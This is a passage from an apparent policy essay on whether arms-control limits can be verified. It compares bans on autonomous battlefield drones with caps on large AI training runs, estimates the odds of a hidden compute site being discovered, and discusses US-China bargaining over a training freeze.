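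The objection is much stronger for battlefield weapons. Where jamming is heavy, drones that had to wait for a person's approval would lose fights to a rival's drones that did not. Since nobody can check the software, a ban on drones that attack without approval would probably fail in a serious war.

Limits on large training runs fall between these cases. As with the naval treaty of 1922, cheating is worthwhile only if it produces a useful lead before the other side finds out and responds. A state with 10,000 hidden chips would need more than nine months for a 10²⁶-operation run. If its rival had an even chance of discovering the site in any three months, the site would stay hidden for nine months only one time in eight. After discovering it, the rival could resume its own training, as Fudenberg and Koh's model of pacing requires. The chance of discovering a run in time depends on good intelligence,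 and it falls each time developers learn to do more with fewer chips.

A lead offers less protection than Bessent's argument implies, because freely available models trail the best ones by only a few months on cyber tasks. China also has reason to suspect that a freeze proposed by the leading country is meant to preserve that country's lead. It would probably want something in return for agreeing, such as access to chips, which Washington is restricting further.
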